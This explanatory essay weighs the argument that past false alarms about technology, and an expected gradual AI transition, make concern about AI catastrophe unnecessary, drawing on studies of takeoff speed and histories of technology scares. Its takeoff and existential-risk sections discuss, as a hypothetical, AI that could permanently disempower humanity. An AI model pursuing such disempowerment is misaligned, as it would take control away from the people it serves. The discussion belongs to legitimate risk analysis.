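# Past false alarms about technology and the argument that a gradual AI transition needs no special concern

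## What is the argument from past false alarms and slow change?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and heads of AI companies think that advanced systems could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. One common reply is based on history. People have feared many new technologies, and most of the disasters they feared never came. Other technologies really were dangerous, but they spread over decades, which gave people time to develop laws, habits and safety devices to manage the dangers. On this view, if AI also arrives gradually, long-term catastrophe needs no special concern now.

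Several versions of this reply appeared in the press in the autumn of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, recommends history as "a helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, the Irish technology columnist Marie Boran (2026) recalls that newspapers of the 1940s called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon take control, and that Victorians thought cycling would give women "bicycle face". Boran expects a columnist thirty years from now to look back on the Great AI Panic of the 2020s, though she grants that it is new for the loudest alarms to come from the people who build the technology.

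Other writers put more weight on institutions. The American political writer Lind (2026) argued in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI, because AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce or defence, and each field has its own rules. Amar Bhidé, a scholar of business and innovation, compared AI to telephones and vaccines in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*. He wrote that such technologies develop through a long series of unforeseen problems, and that courts, legislatures and police contain the conflict and crime that come with them.

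Boran's example of bicycles and Bhidé's example of aeroplanes are different kinds of evidence. The fear that cycling would ruin women's faces proved false, but aeroplanes were used in war, and Bhidé argues that societies learned to live with them.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has two strands that lead to one conclusion. The false-alarm strand runs:

1. Most past warnings that a new technology would bring disaster were wrong.
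2. The warning about AI resembles those warnings.
3. So the warning about AI is probably wrong too.

The adaptation strand runs:

4. Many past technologies carried real dangers, but they spread slowly, and societies made them safer along the way.
5. AI will also change the world gradually.
6. When change is gradual, problems appear while people can still correct them.
7. So people can handle AI's problems as they appear.

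From either strand, the sceptic concludes:

8. Special early concern about catastrophe from AI is unnecessary.

The second route to that conclusion is the slow-transition argument.

To support the false-alarm part of the argument, a historian would have to count past warnings, including those that came true, and judge whether there was any danger in each case. The historian would also have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. Warnings about coffee and nuclear weapons both concerned something new, and someone would have to argue which of them warnings about AI resemble.

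Another approach is to compare forecasters' track records. The Dutch historian Bregman (2026) does this in *Yes, you should panic about AI* and reaches the opposite conclusion from Boran. Bregman argues that a small group of experts has made wild-sounding predictions about AI for ten years and has been right, while the critics who called AI a con have repeatedly been wrong. A good record of predicting what AI will be able to do is a reason to take those experts seriously, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe, which their record does not yet include.

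The adaptation strand depends on a history of how soon people noticed harms, who fixed them, and whether the fixes kept up with the technology's spread. It also depends on a forecast of AI's pace. The fullest statement comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), who expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did. They don't go as far as the sceptic, who concludes that a gradual transition needs no special concern. They oppose drastic measures against superintelligent AI, but they want governments to build resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan writes of readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

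The two strands can also conflict. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) listed a century of failed prophecies of doom, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 claim that a nuclear world war was coming and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller then quoted with approval a *New York Times* editorial: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint is the reason no nuclear war came, Morgenthau was right about the danger but wrong that people were powerless to prevent it. His case then supports the adaptation strand and counts against the false-alarm strand. Mueller could answer that the danger was never great, and his mention of "supposedly civilization-ending" weapons suggests this view. But then the absence of nuclear war would not be evidence that societies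 can restrain dangerous innovations.

An averted danger poses another problem for the sceptic, who concludes that early concern is unnecessary. It shows that people can cope, but they coped because somebody took a warning seriously before the harm arrived.

### Four ways for a feared danger not to appear

"It never happened" can describe four different histories.

| Outcome | What it means | Example |
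|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The danger did not exist, or was far smaller than claimed. | "Bicycle face" |
| Averted danger | The danger was real, and did not materialise because people acted on the warning. | The unchecked spread of nuclear weapons, which a treaty, inspections and decades of diplomacy held back |
| Absorbed danger | The danger was real and did harm, which societies then reduced to a level they accepted. | Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer |
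| Untested warning | Nobody can score the warning yet, because the technology was never built or the conditions never arose. | "Grey goo", a swarm of self-copying nanomachines that consumes all life |

Kapoor and Narayanan discuss nuclear weapons and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders responded with better software testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to the internet. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took far more effort, with an international inspectorate, constant diplomacy and at times military confrontation, and several more states still acquired the bomb.

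Sorting real cases takes judgement. Boran puts grey goo among the overblown panics. The engineer Eric Drexler raised the idea in a 1986 book and later wished he had never coined the term, and the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, judged the scenario too remote to concern regulators. But nobody has built the self-replicating machines, so humanity's survival is not evidence that the warning was wrong. Experts may have had good reasons to think it was, but those reasons come from physics and chemistry. Calling a danger averted also takes judgement, because one has to show that it would have come if people had done nothing, and no one can observe that.

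Warnings that come as probabilities are even harder to judge. Mueller criticizes the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, joking that if people are still here in ten years, the alarmists can announce that they were 90 percent right. But the forecast itself gives humanity a 90 percent chance of surviving, so surviving one decade would do little to refute it. To tell a sound forecast from a false alarm, an outsider needs many such forecasts or some direct knowledge of the danger.

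A list of dangers that failed to appear also leaves out correct warnings that nobody acted on in time. Any estimate of how often warnings are right has to include them.

### Three senses of "gradual"

The adaptation strand depends on AI arriving gradually, and writers use that word for at least three things.

One claim is that capabilities improve without jumps. The economist Robin Hanson uses "lumpiness" for the opposite, progress that comes in a few large leaps. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2018) argued that we should expect few leaps because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and so usually comes earlier.

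Another is that a long time passes between AI's first large effects and its full effects. Researchers use the term "takeoff" for AI's shift from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

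Christiano wanted a test economists could apply, so he defined a takeoff as slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year, and likewise if an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. World output now grows just under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. In nearly all of economic history, output doubled over a given period only after an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. AI Impacts found apparent exceptions only before 3000 BC, where any estimate of output is very rough.

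"Slow" here means slow compared with an overnight explosion. A takeoff with only a few years of visibly strange growth could pass Christiano's test, though Bostrom would call it moderate. Those years still matter to Christiano's side, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, because people would see that something huge was under way, could test AI systems somewhat weaker than humans, and could involve governments. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

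Tom Davidson showed how much these first two senses can differ in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In his model, capabilities rise continuously with research effort. He guessed that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, as he estimated it would from human investment alone, the transition takes eight years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks gave twelve years. When Davidson let AI do a growing share of the research that improves AI, the transition shortened to five years, and when he varied all the uncertain inputs, the median was about three.

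So progress can be continuous and still fast. The exact figure is much less reliable than this general point. Davidson thought the gap could plausibly be anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold, and one in ten runs of the model gave more than a decade.

The last sense of "gradual" is a lag between invention and use. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households, can take decades after the technology works. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly have this sense in mind. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a laboratory breakthrough would not be evidence against their view.

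But slow adoption across the economy does not delay every kind of harm. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can misuse a new system without waiting for offices and factories to reorganise around it. They therefore do not infer from slow diffusion that there is no catastrophic risk. Their case for safety rests mainly on the claims that people can keep control of AI through limits outside the systems themselves, and that defenders can keep up with attackers. They add in the guide that a reader can coherently accept their economics and reject their views on safety.

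A lag can even hide what is coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, objected to Christiano that regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years while laboratories went on to develop far more dangerous systems. The public would then see little change until very late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that growth at a constant rate can produce a similar surprise. Suppose that AI makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year while everything else stays the same size. Total output grows by about 3 percent over the first five years and nearly doubles over the next five. Someone who watched only total output would have had little warning during the first five years, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

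These cases all cast doubt on the premise that problems appear while people can still correct them. Whether the premise holds depends on which sense of "gradual" turns out to describe AI and on which harm is being considered.

### Existential catastrophe and permanent harm

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. In the second case, people survive but can never recover, for instance under a tyranny that can't be removed. A war or plague that kills many millions is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors can rebuild.

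People who take a long view consider how long a harm lasts as well as how large it is, because duration can outweigh size. If a disaster halved the world's standard of living for fifty years before a full recovery, the total loss would equal twenty-five years at the normal standard. A permanent loss of a tenth would pass that total after 250 years and keep growing. How much this matters depends on how much weight one gives to people not yet born. Someone who counts only people alive today will care a great deal about extinction but has less reason to single out a mild permanent loss.

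Whether adaptation can work at all also depends on whether the harm is permanent. The institutions that Bhidé praises learn largely from harm already done. A court hears a case after an injury, and its judgment makes the next injury less likely, but this works only if someone is left who can bring the case and enforce the ruling. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) raises this worry in its headline and calls for slower innovation despite the practical and political difficulty. Davidson thought that by the end of the takeoff he described, there would very likely be AI that could permanently disempower humanity "if it wanted to". Whether any system would want to, or would get the chance, is a separate dispute. A slower takeoff would give people longer to settle it, but they would have to do so before such a system acted, because they couldn't correct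 the mistake afterwards.

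## How often have warnings about new technologies been wrong?

The sceptic's argument from false alarms starts with the claim that most past warnings of technological disaster were wrong. Nobody has counted all such warnings, though researchers have proposed a dataset that would attempt it. The two studies that come closest each checked a list of past scares against later science. One found that fewer than 5 percent were confirmed false alarms, and the other found about 40 percent. The figures differ largely because the researchers started from different lists and used different definitions.

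### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Union's European Environment Agency published a volume of case histories in which officials had ignored an early warning. The volume's editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. The precautionary principle holds that regulators should act against a suspected danger before the proof is complete, and its critics say that it leads to a great many needless rules. Hansen and Tickner tried to find the missing examples to test that criticism in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the Agency's second volume (2013). They built on an earlier paper by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

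Hansen and Tickner call a case a "regulatory false positive" if a regulator acted to reduce a suspected risk, with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, and later evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. Ordering more research does not count as action. High confidence begins at 67 percent on the scale they use, which comes from the United Nations' climate panel.

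They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had described as false positives. For each one, they looked for a scientific review by an international body such as the World Health Organization (WHO). If there was no recent one, they turned to national agencies, and then to journals.

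| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that no regulator acted on | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critic looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks include damage to the ozone layer, radon gas in houses, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. All 28 had appeared in print as examples of needless alarm.

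Some of the other cases, such as nitrites, are hard to classify. Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but in the body they can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the harmful chemicals. Critics later listed nitrites among the great unfounded scares, but they look more like a real danger that people reduced.

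The four confirmed false positives are these:

- **Swine flu.** In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had the injection before officials suspended the programme. Doctors had by then reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came.
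- **Saccharin.** In 1977 US regulators required a warning label on this artificial sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think that it does not have this effect in people.
- **Food irradiation.** The US Food and Drug Administration approved irradiated canned bacon in 1963 and withdrew its approval in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It approved no further uses until the 1980s. A WHO review in 1981 found the food safe to eat. The verdict covers consumers only, because Hansen and Tickner found no similar evidence about the workers who run the equipment.
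- **Southern corn leaf blight.** This crop disease had done great damage the year before, so in 1971 the Department of Agriculture arranged for extra planting. The blight did return, but it did far less harm, probably because of the weather.

Only saccharin and irradiation involve a technology that people feared. The other two are predictions about a virus and a plant disease.

Hansen and Tickner also think that most of these decisions were reasonable when officials made them. As of 1976, a major epidemic had followed every new flu strain on record. That history is a better reason for the warning than for the response. A member of the vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers. Four had minor symptoms and the other two had none, and the researchers concluded that mass vaccination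 was unnecessary.

### How much the four cases can show

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare and that fear of them should not stop regulators from taking precautions. Their count of four false positives is too unreliable to support this conclusion.

Hansen and Tickner's count of false alarms depends heavily on their condition that a regulator acted on the warning. In 1998 a small study of twelve children suggested that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the study's authors withdrew their support for the finding. This was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it did harm because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. But health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner do not count it. Their rule probably excludes weak warnings more often than strong ones, since regulators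 are more likely to act when there is some evidence.

Without that condition, the number of false alarms rises from four to 15 if all 11 of the alarms that regulators ignored were groundless. If all 32 undecided cases also prove harmless, it rises to 47, just over half of the 88 cases. The same list could therefore support a claim that false alarms are rare or that they are common, depending on how one classifies the doubtful cases.

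The 28 real risks are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had labelled many uncertain risks as real without evidence of actual or potential harm, for instance by treating cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and colleagues replied in the same journal, and the 2013 chapter concedes that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

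Warnings are also hard to classify when the harm is real but smaller than some people expected. A US government assessment in 1996 found that acid rain had damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east, but that most forests showed no known harm. Under the study's criteria, that damage is enough to make acid rain a "real risk". Someone who had expected forests to die across the continent could read the same assessment as evidence that the warnings were exaggerated.

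Twenty-eight of the list's 88 entries cite a single booklet, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Another 15 cite *Junk Science Judo*, a 2001 book by Steven Milloy, a critic of regulation. People who compile such lists leave out correct warnings that no one disputes and minor scares that everyone has forgotten. Dividing four by 88 therefore does not give the share of warnings that were false. Hansen and Tickner also had no comparable count of missed warnings to set beside the four false alarms. The case histories in the Agency's volumes are mostly missed warnings because the editors were looking for them.

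The study does give good grounds for a narrower conclusion, that critics' claims about imaginary past dangers are worth checking, because in roughly a third of these cases the danger was probably real. Even a reader who accepts some of Cox's objections would have trouble dismissing the dangers of radon, ozone loss and second-hand smoke.

### Mobile phones, thirty years on

The undecided cases could change the result most, and mobile phones are among the most studied of them. By 1993 the United States had a scare over phones and cancer. David Reynard had said on *Larry King Live* that his wife's phone caused the cancer that killed her, and Reason's *Fear of Phoning* (1993) compared his reasoning to blaming black cats for illness. In 2011, after two large studies had linked phone use to certain tumours of the head, the WHO's cancer agency classed the radio waves that phones emit as "possibly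 carcinogenic". Hansen and Tickner left the case open in 2013, partly because researchers knew little about the effects of more than ten years of use.

The evidence from people is now much better, and most of it is reassuring. In *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, a review commissioned by the WHO, Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues (2024) examined 63 articles with participants from 22 countries. They estimated that mobile phone users were 1 percent more likely than others to develop glioma, a type of brain cancer, with a margin of error from 11 percent less likely to 13 percent more likely. The risk did not rise with years of use, hours spent on calls or number of calls. They concluded with "moderate" certainty that phones do not increase the risk.

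National statistics fit this result. According to *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use*, rates of most brain tumours in the United States stayed stable between 2000 and 2021, by which time the country had more phone subscriptions than people. If phones caused a large rise in brain cancer within ten or twenty years, the rise should have appeared by then. In a September 2026 Scientific American article, *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*, Pappas also describes a 2024 study that followed more than 250,000 people and found no increase in brain cancer.

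Animal studies are less settled. A US government programme reported more brain and heart tumours in male rats after heavy exposure. *Radiofrequencies and cancer* (Phonegate Team, 2025), an article by a campaign group, points to another WHO-commissioned review that found the animal evidence more robust. To check the American result, the Japanese team in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity* exposed rats for more than 18 hours a day over two years. Neither this team nor its Korean counterpart found a significant change in tumour rates, according to *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer*, by the Australian radiation agency ARPANSA. Critics cited in Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026) reply that the teams tested only one dose and had too little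 statistical power to detect an effect.

Some researchers also reject the reassuring reading of the human data. Frank, Moskowitz and colleagues, in *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al*, say serious flaws undermine the 2024 review. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use*, point out that brain tumours take around 30 years to develop. They propose that phones make existing tumours grow faster, so cases would appear earlier. According to EMF-Portal, which tracks research on electromagnetic fields, advisers to the WHO's cancer agency want the agency to reassess the question by 2029.

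The original fear of a large increase in brain cancer now seems to have been a false alarm, though a small effect, or one that takes longer to appear, is still possible. Hansen and Tickner use stricter rules and might keep the case open as long as expert panels disagree. Even if they closed it, their count might stay at four. The expert bodies they cite mostly advised caution and further research, so Hansen and Tickner could move the case to the alarms on which no regulator acted.

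### Mazur's thirty-one controversies

A fairer way to estimate how often warnings are wrong is to use a list compiled before most of the outcomes were known. The American scholar Edward Lawless published one in 1977, and Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), checked how the cases had turned out. All 31 were public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), a notice for a talk on the book, mentions the contraceptive pill, DDT, thalidomide, asbestos and the storage of radioactive waste.

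Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42 percent) were not, according to J. W. Anderson's review in Resources, *True Warnings and False Alarms*. With only 31 cases, the true share of false warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths, if the cases were a random sample.

The warnings on Lawless's list are not a random sample, because a warning had to become a public controversy to be included. Those that scientists raised quietly and everyone ignored are missing. The verdicts also depend on who gives them. Hansen and Tickner took monosodium glutamate and mercury in fish from Mazur's book as alleged false alarms and scored both as real risks. Still, Mazur's result is better evidence about the sceptic's first premise than a list of bad predictions, and it does not support the claim that most warnings were false alarms.

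Mazur also asked whether a careful reader could have told the true warnings from the false ones early on. The best clue was the source. Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that arose on their own were also more likely to be true than those that appeared when the news was already full of health scares. The amount of publicity did not help distinguish true warnings from false ones, and neither did efforts by journalists or campaigners to stir it up.

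These tendencies have large exceptions. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* fails both of Mazur's tests, because she wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her readers remembered both a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. Yet the book made DDT notorious, and her case against it became perhaps the most important in the rise of the environmental movement.

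Mazur's clues are hard to apply to AI. Many people who warn of catastrophe work at leading research institutions, which would count in their favour. But the scientists in his cases whose warnings proved right were mostly reporting something they had found, such as a toxic effect, while a warning about future AI systems is partly a forecast.

### Panics and manufactured doubt

Popular lists of false alarms include many fears about morals, manners and children's minds, which neither study covers. Researchers mostly study how these fears spread, and only sometimes whether they were justified.

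The psychologist Amy Orben describes a "Sisyphean cycle" of worry about technology, which Magid (2024) summarises in four stages in *They Built What?!*, an article for the online-safety organisation ConnectSafely. A society starts to worry about a new technology. Politicians take up the worry, often for their own gain, and leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists lack a theory that carries over from earlier technologies, so they have to start again. Their work is too slow to guide policy, and by then attention has moved to a newer technology. Researchers have asked nearly the same questions about addiction to radio, comic books, television, video games and social media.

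This is a complaint about science and politics, and it does not imply that the fears were wrong. If research never catches up, many of the old questions remain unanswered.

Some writers conclude from past false alarms that new warnings deserve scepticism. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in a 2013 article on "technopanics" that people regularly exaggerate the threats from information technology, and that societies usually do better by adapting than by imposing restrictions in advance. Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn describe a "privacy panic cycle" in which fear of a technology rises, subsides as people get used to it, and then shifts to something else. An article from the Genetic Literacy Project, a science website, applies a similar cycle to generative AI and asserts that "the tech apocalypse never arrives".

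Fading fear of a technology is poor evidence that it was safe, because people get used to dangerous things as well as safe ones. People can also worry about the wrong danger. Magid admits that his 1994 guide to online child safety dwelt on risks that turned out to be rare and left out others that mattered more, and that his early work did not mention cyberbullying. Someone looking back could call the guide either a false alarm or a missed warning.

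Companies can produce the opposite error by making a real danger look like a panic. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some regulated businesses recruited respected scientists, media experts and politicians in case anyone linked a product to a hazard. When a warning came, these people denied the risk in the press or stressed how uncertain it was, whether or not it was real. The makers of leaded petrol and asbestos also disputed the evidence against their products for decades. An outsider reviewing such a case later finds experts on both sides and may well classify it as undecided or as a scare.

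Hansen and Tickner suggest that this could partly explain why they found so many alleged false alarms and so few real ones, but they do not show how many of the 88 began this way. A slanted source can still be right, as the American Council on Science and Health's booklet was about two of their four confirmed cases, saccharin and irradiation. Officials also have reason to play down a danger, because the public expects an agency to act once it admits a problem.

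### Which old fears are genuine?

Many lists of technology panics repeat stories from earlier lists. A story should count as a failed warning only if there is evidence that people gave the warning at the time.

Early railways are the standard example. Magid repeats the claim that people feared the speed of trains could drive passengers insane, but he cites no doctor, newspaper or book of the period. Some Victorians may well have believed it, but without a period source the claim should count as legend, and it does not show that informed people expected a disaster.

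Fear of the portable camera is much better documented. In 1890, two years after George Eastman introduced the Kodak, the *Hawaiian Gazette* printed the lines "Have you seen the Kodak fiend? Well, he has seen you." In 1901, the *New York Times* reported, President Theodore Roosevelt told a policeman to block a 15-year-old who was trying to photograph him outside a church. This warning came true, but the danger was small. Strangers did begin to photograph people without permission, and most of us now accept that as part of being in public.

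The fear of radio also has a source, a 1941 article in the *Journal of Pediatrics*. It reported that more than half of several hundred children between six and sixteen were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Of the three stories, this looks most like a false alarm, though it came from a scientific journal. Magid's list even includes the millennium bug, but he notes that programmers had fixed most of the affected systems in time.

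### Grey goo

Some warnings cannot be counted as right or wrong. One is the warning about grey goo, a runaway swarm of self-copying nanomachines that Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation*. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the idea to a much wider public in 2000 with the *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

Drexler later changed his assessment. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturing with molecular precision would not require machines that could move around and copy themselves. Fixed factories would be simpler and more efficient, so engineers would have no practical reason to build mobile, self-copying machines, and building one by accident would be very hard. They accepted that someone might still build one on purpose, but they thought deliberate misuse of the technology, such as making weapons, was a more pressing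 concern.

The Genetic Literacy Project article treats Joy's essay as a panic that passed, and notes that *Wired* published a calmer piece eight years later. But the magazine's change of tone is not evidence about what such a machine would do. Drexler's revision is much better evidence because it rests on an argument about how engineers would design the factories.

Billions of people have used mobile phones for decades, so each year of stable cancer rates makes it less likely that phones greatly increase cancer risk. Another year without a grey goo disaster provides no such evidence, because there has been no exposure to measure. Warnings of an existential catastrophe from AI more capable than today's are also untested, so a tally of past scares should count them as neither right nor wrong.

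## What happened when people acted on a warning early?

A count of true and false warnings leaves out how people responded to them. When people acted on a warning and no disaster followed, it can be hard to tell whether they averted a danger or the alarm was false. This difficulty varies greatly across four well-known precautions.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley about the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller warned that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and cause more fusion, until the reaction spread through all the air on Earth.

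J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, an expert on how hot gases lose energy. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that the two men decided they needed experiments to rule out the danger. Hans Bethe, the head of the laboratory's theory division, estimated that the chance was very low. But when the laboratory tested the first bomb in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

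The physicists responded to the warning with a calculation, which took little more than their time. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set it out in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments carry off at most 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. The fragments collide with other nuclei and keep the air hot, but some of the energy passes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so that energy escapes.

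The three physicists compared the gain with the loss at each temperature, and where they lacked data they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The loss was always larger. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor" and found it "disquieting" that it fell as the air got hotter. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher quotes the lowest figure, about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV.

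The calculation of whether a bomb could end the world found a margin of only 1.6, but that was at 10 MeV, which corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. At that temperature, nitrogen nuclei rarely have enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion, so they hardly fuse.

The best-known number in this story comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In it, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in the 1946 report and no basis for deriving one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably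 made the figure up. In a reply to a later alarm, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

The 1946 report was less emphatic, mentioning a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way and recommending further work. That work became more urgent with hydrogen bombs, which release a hundred to a thousand times more energy than the early bombs. In 1952 a new particle accelerator began operating at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Alexander Zucker and others measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the measurements. Wiescher and Langanke write that fusion proved less likely than Teller's group had assumed, but Wiescher's separate account says the measurements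 confirmed Teller's estimate. Either result supports the conclusion that the air could not ignite.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what it would take to ignite the oceans. They found that it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with about twenty times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The largest bomb ever exploded released about 50 megatons.

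The warning was therefore a false alarm. We know this from the physics, since survival alone would prove little. The calculation gave the physicists grounds for going ahead with the test, but it did not make the test any safer, and they went ahead before anyone had checked its main input by experiment.

### Recombinant DNA

Thirty years later, biologists did stop work. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, to DNA from a virus that can cause cancer. They planned to put the combined (or "recombinant") DNA into living bacteria. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might escape and colonise people. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. Grace (2015) tells this story in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,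 which works on the risks of AI.

In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard his talk voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on three types of experiment. Some scientists thought the fears were baseless, but everyone complied.

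The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed riskier, and that a few experiments should still wait. The precautions included better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines based on this approach and made them a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily.

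The main drawback was delay. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, recalled losing about two years. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further than the NIH and banned the research for three months, then extended the ban to six. The biochemist David Hogness warned in 1977 that the bureaucracy would delay benefits such as bacteria that make insulin, which was in short supply. David Baltimore, one of the conference organisers, thought worry about artificial organisms had probably also drawn attention away from natural germs, which he considered more promising as weapons.

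The rules had one clear benefit whether or not the organisms were dangerous. Many researchers had recently come from other fields and handled microbes in ways that shocked their more experienced colleagues, and the new rules forced them to learn basic laboratory safety.

Grace concludes that the dangers of an accident "appear to have been close to non-existent". Biologists later learned that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed. The NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence came in, and by 2015 the guidelines placed few limits on the research.

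Scientists still disagree about whether the pause was a mistake. Watson signed the 1974 call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind and came to regard the whole effort as an error. Some of Berg's colleagues say the scientists should have known better. The microbiologist Bernard Davis had already argued that altered bacteria would compete poorly with wild ones and so posed no risk to the public.

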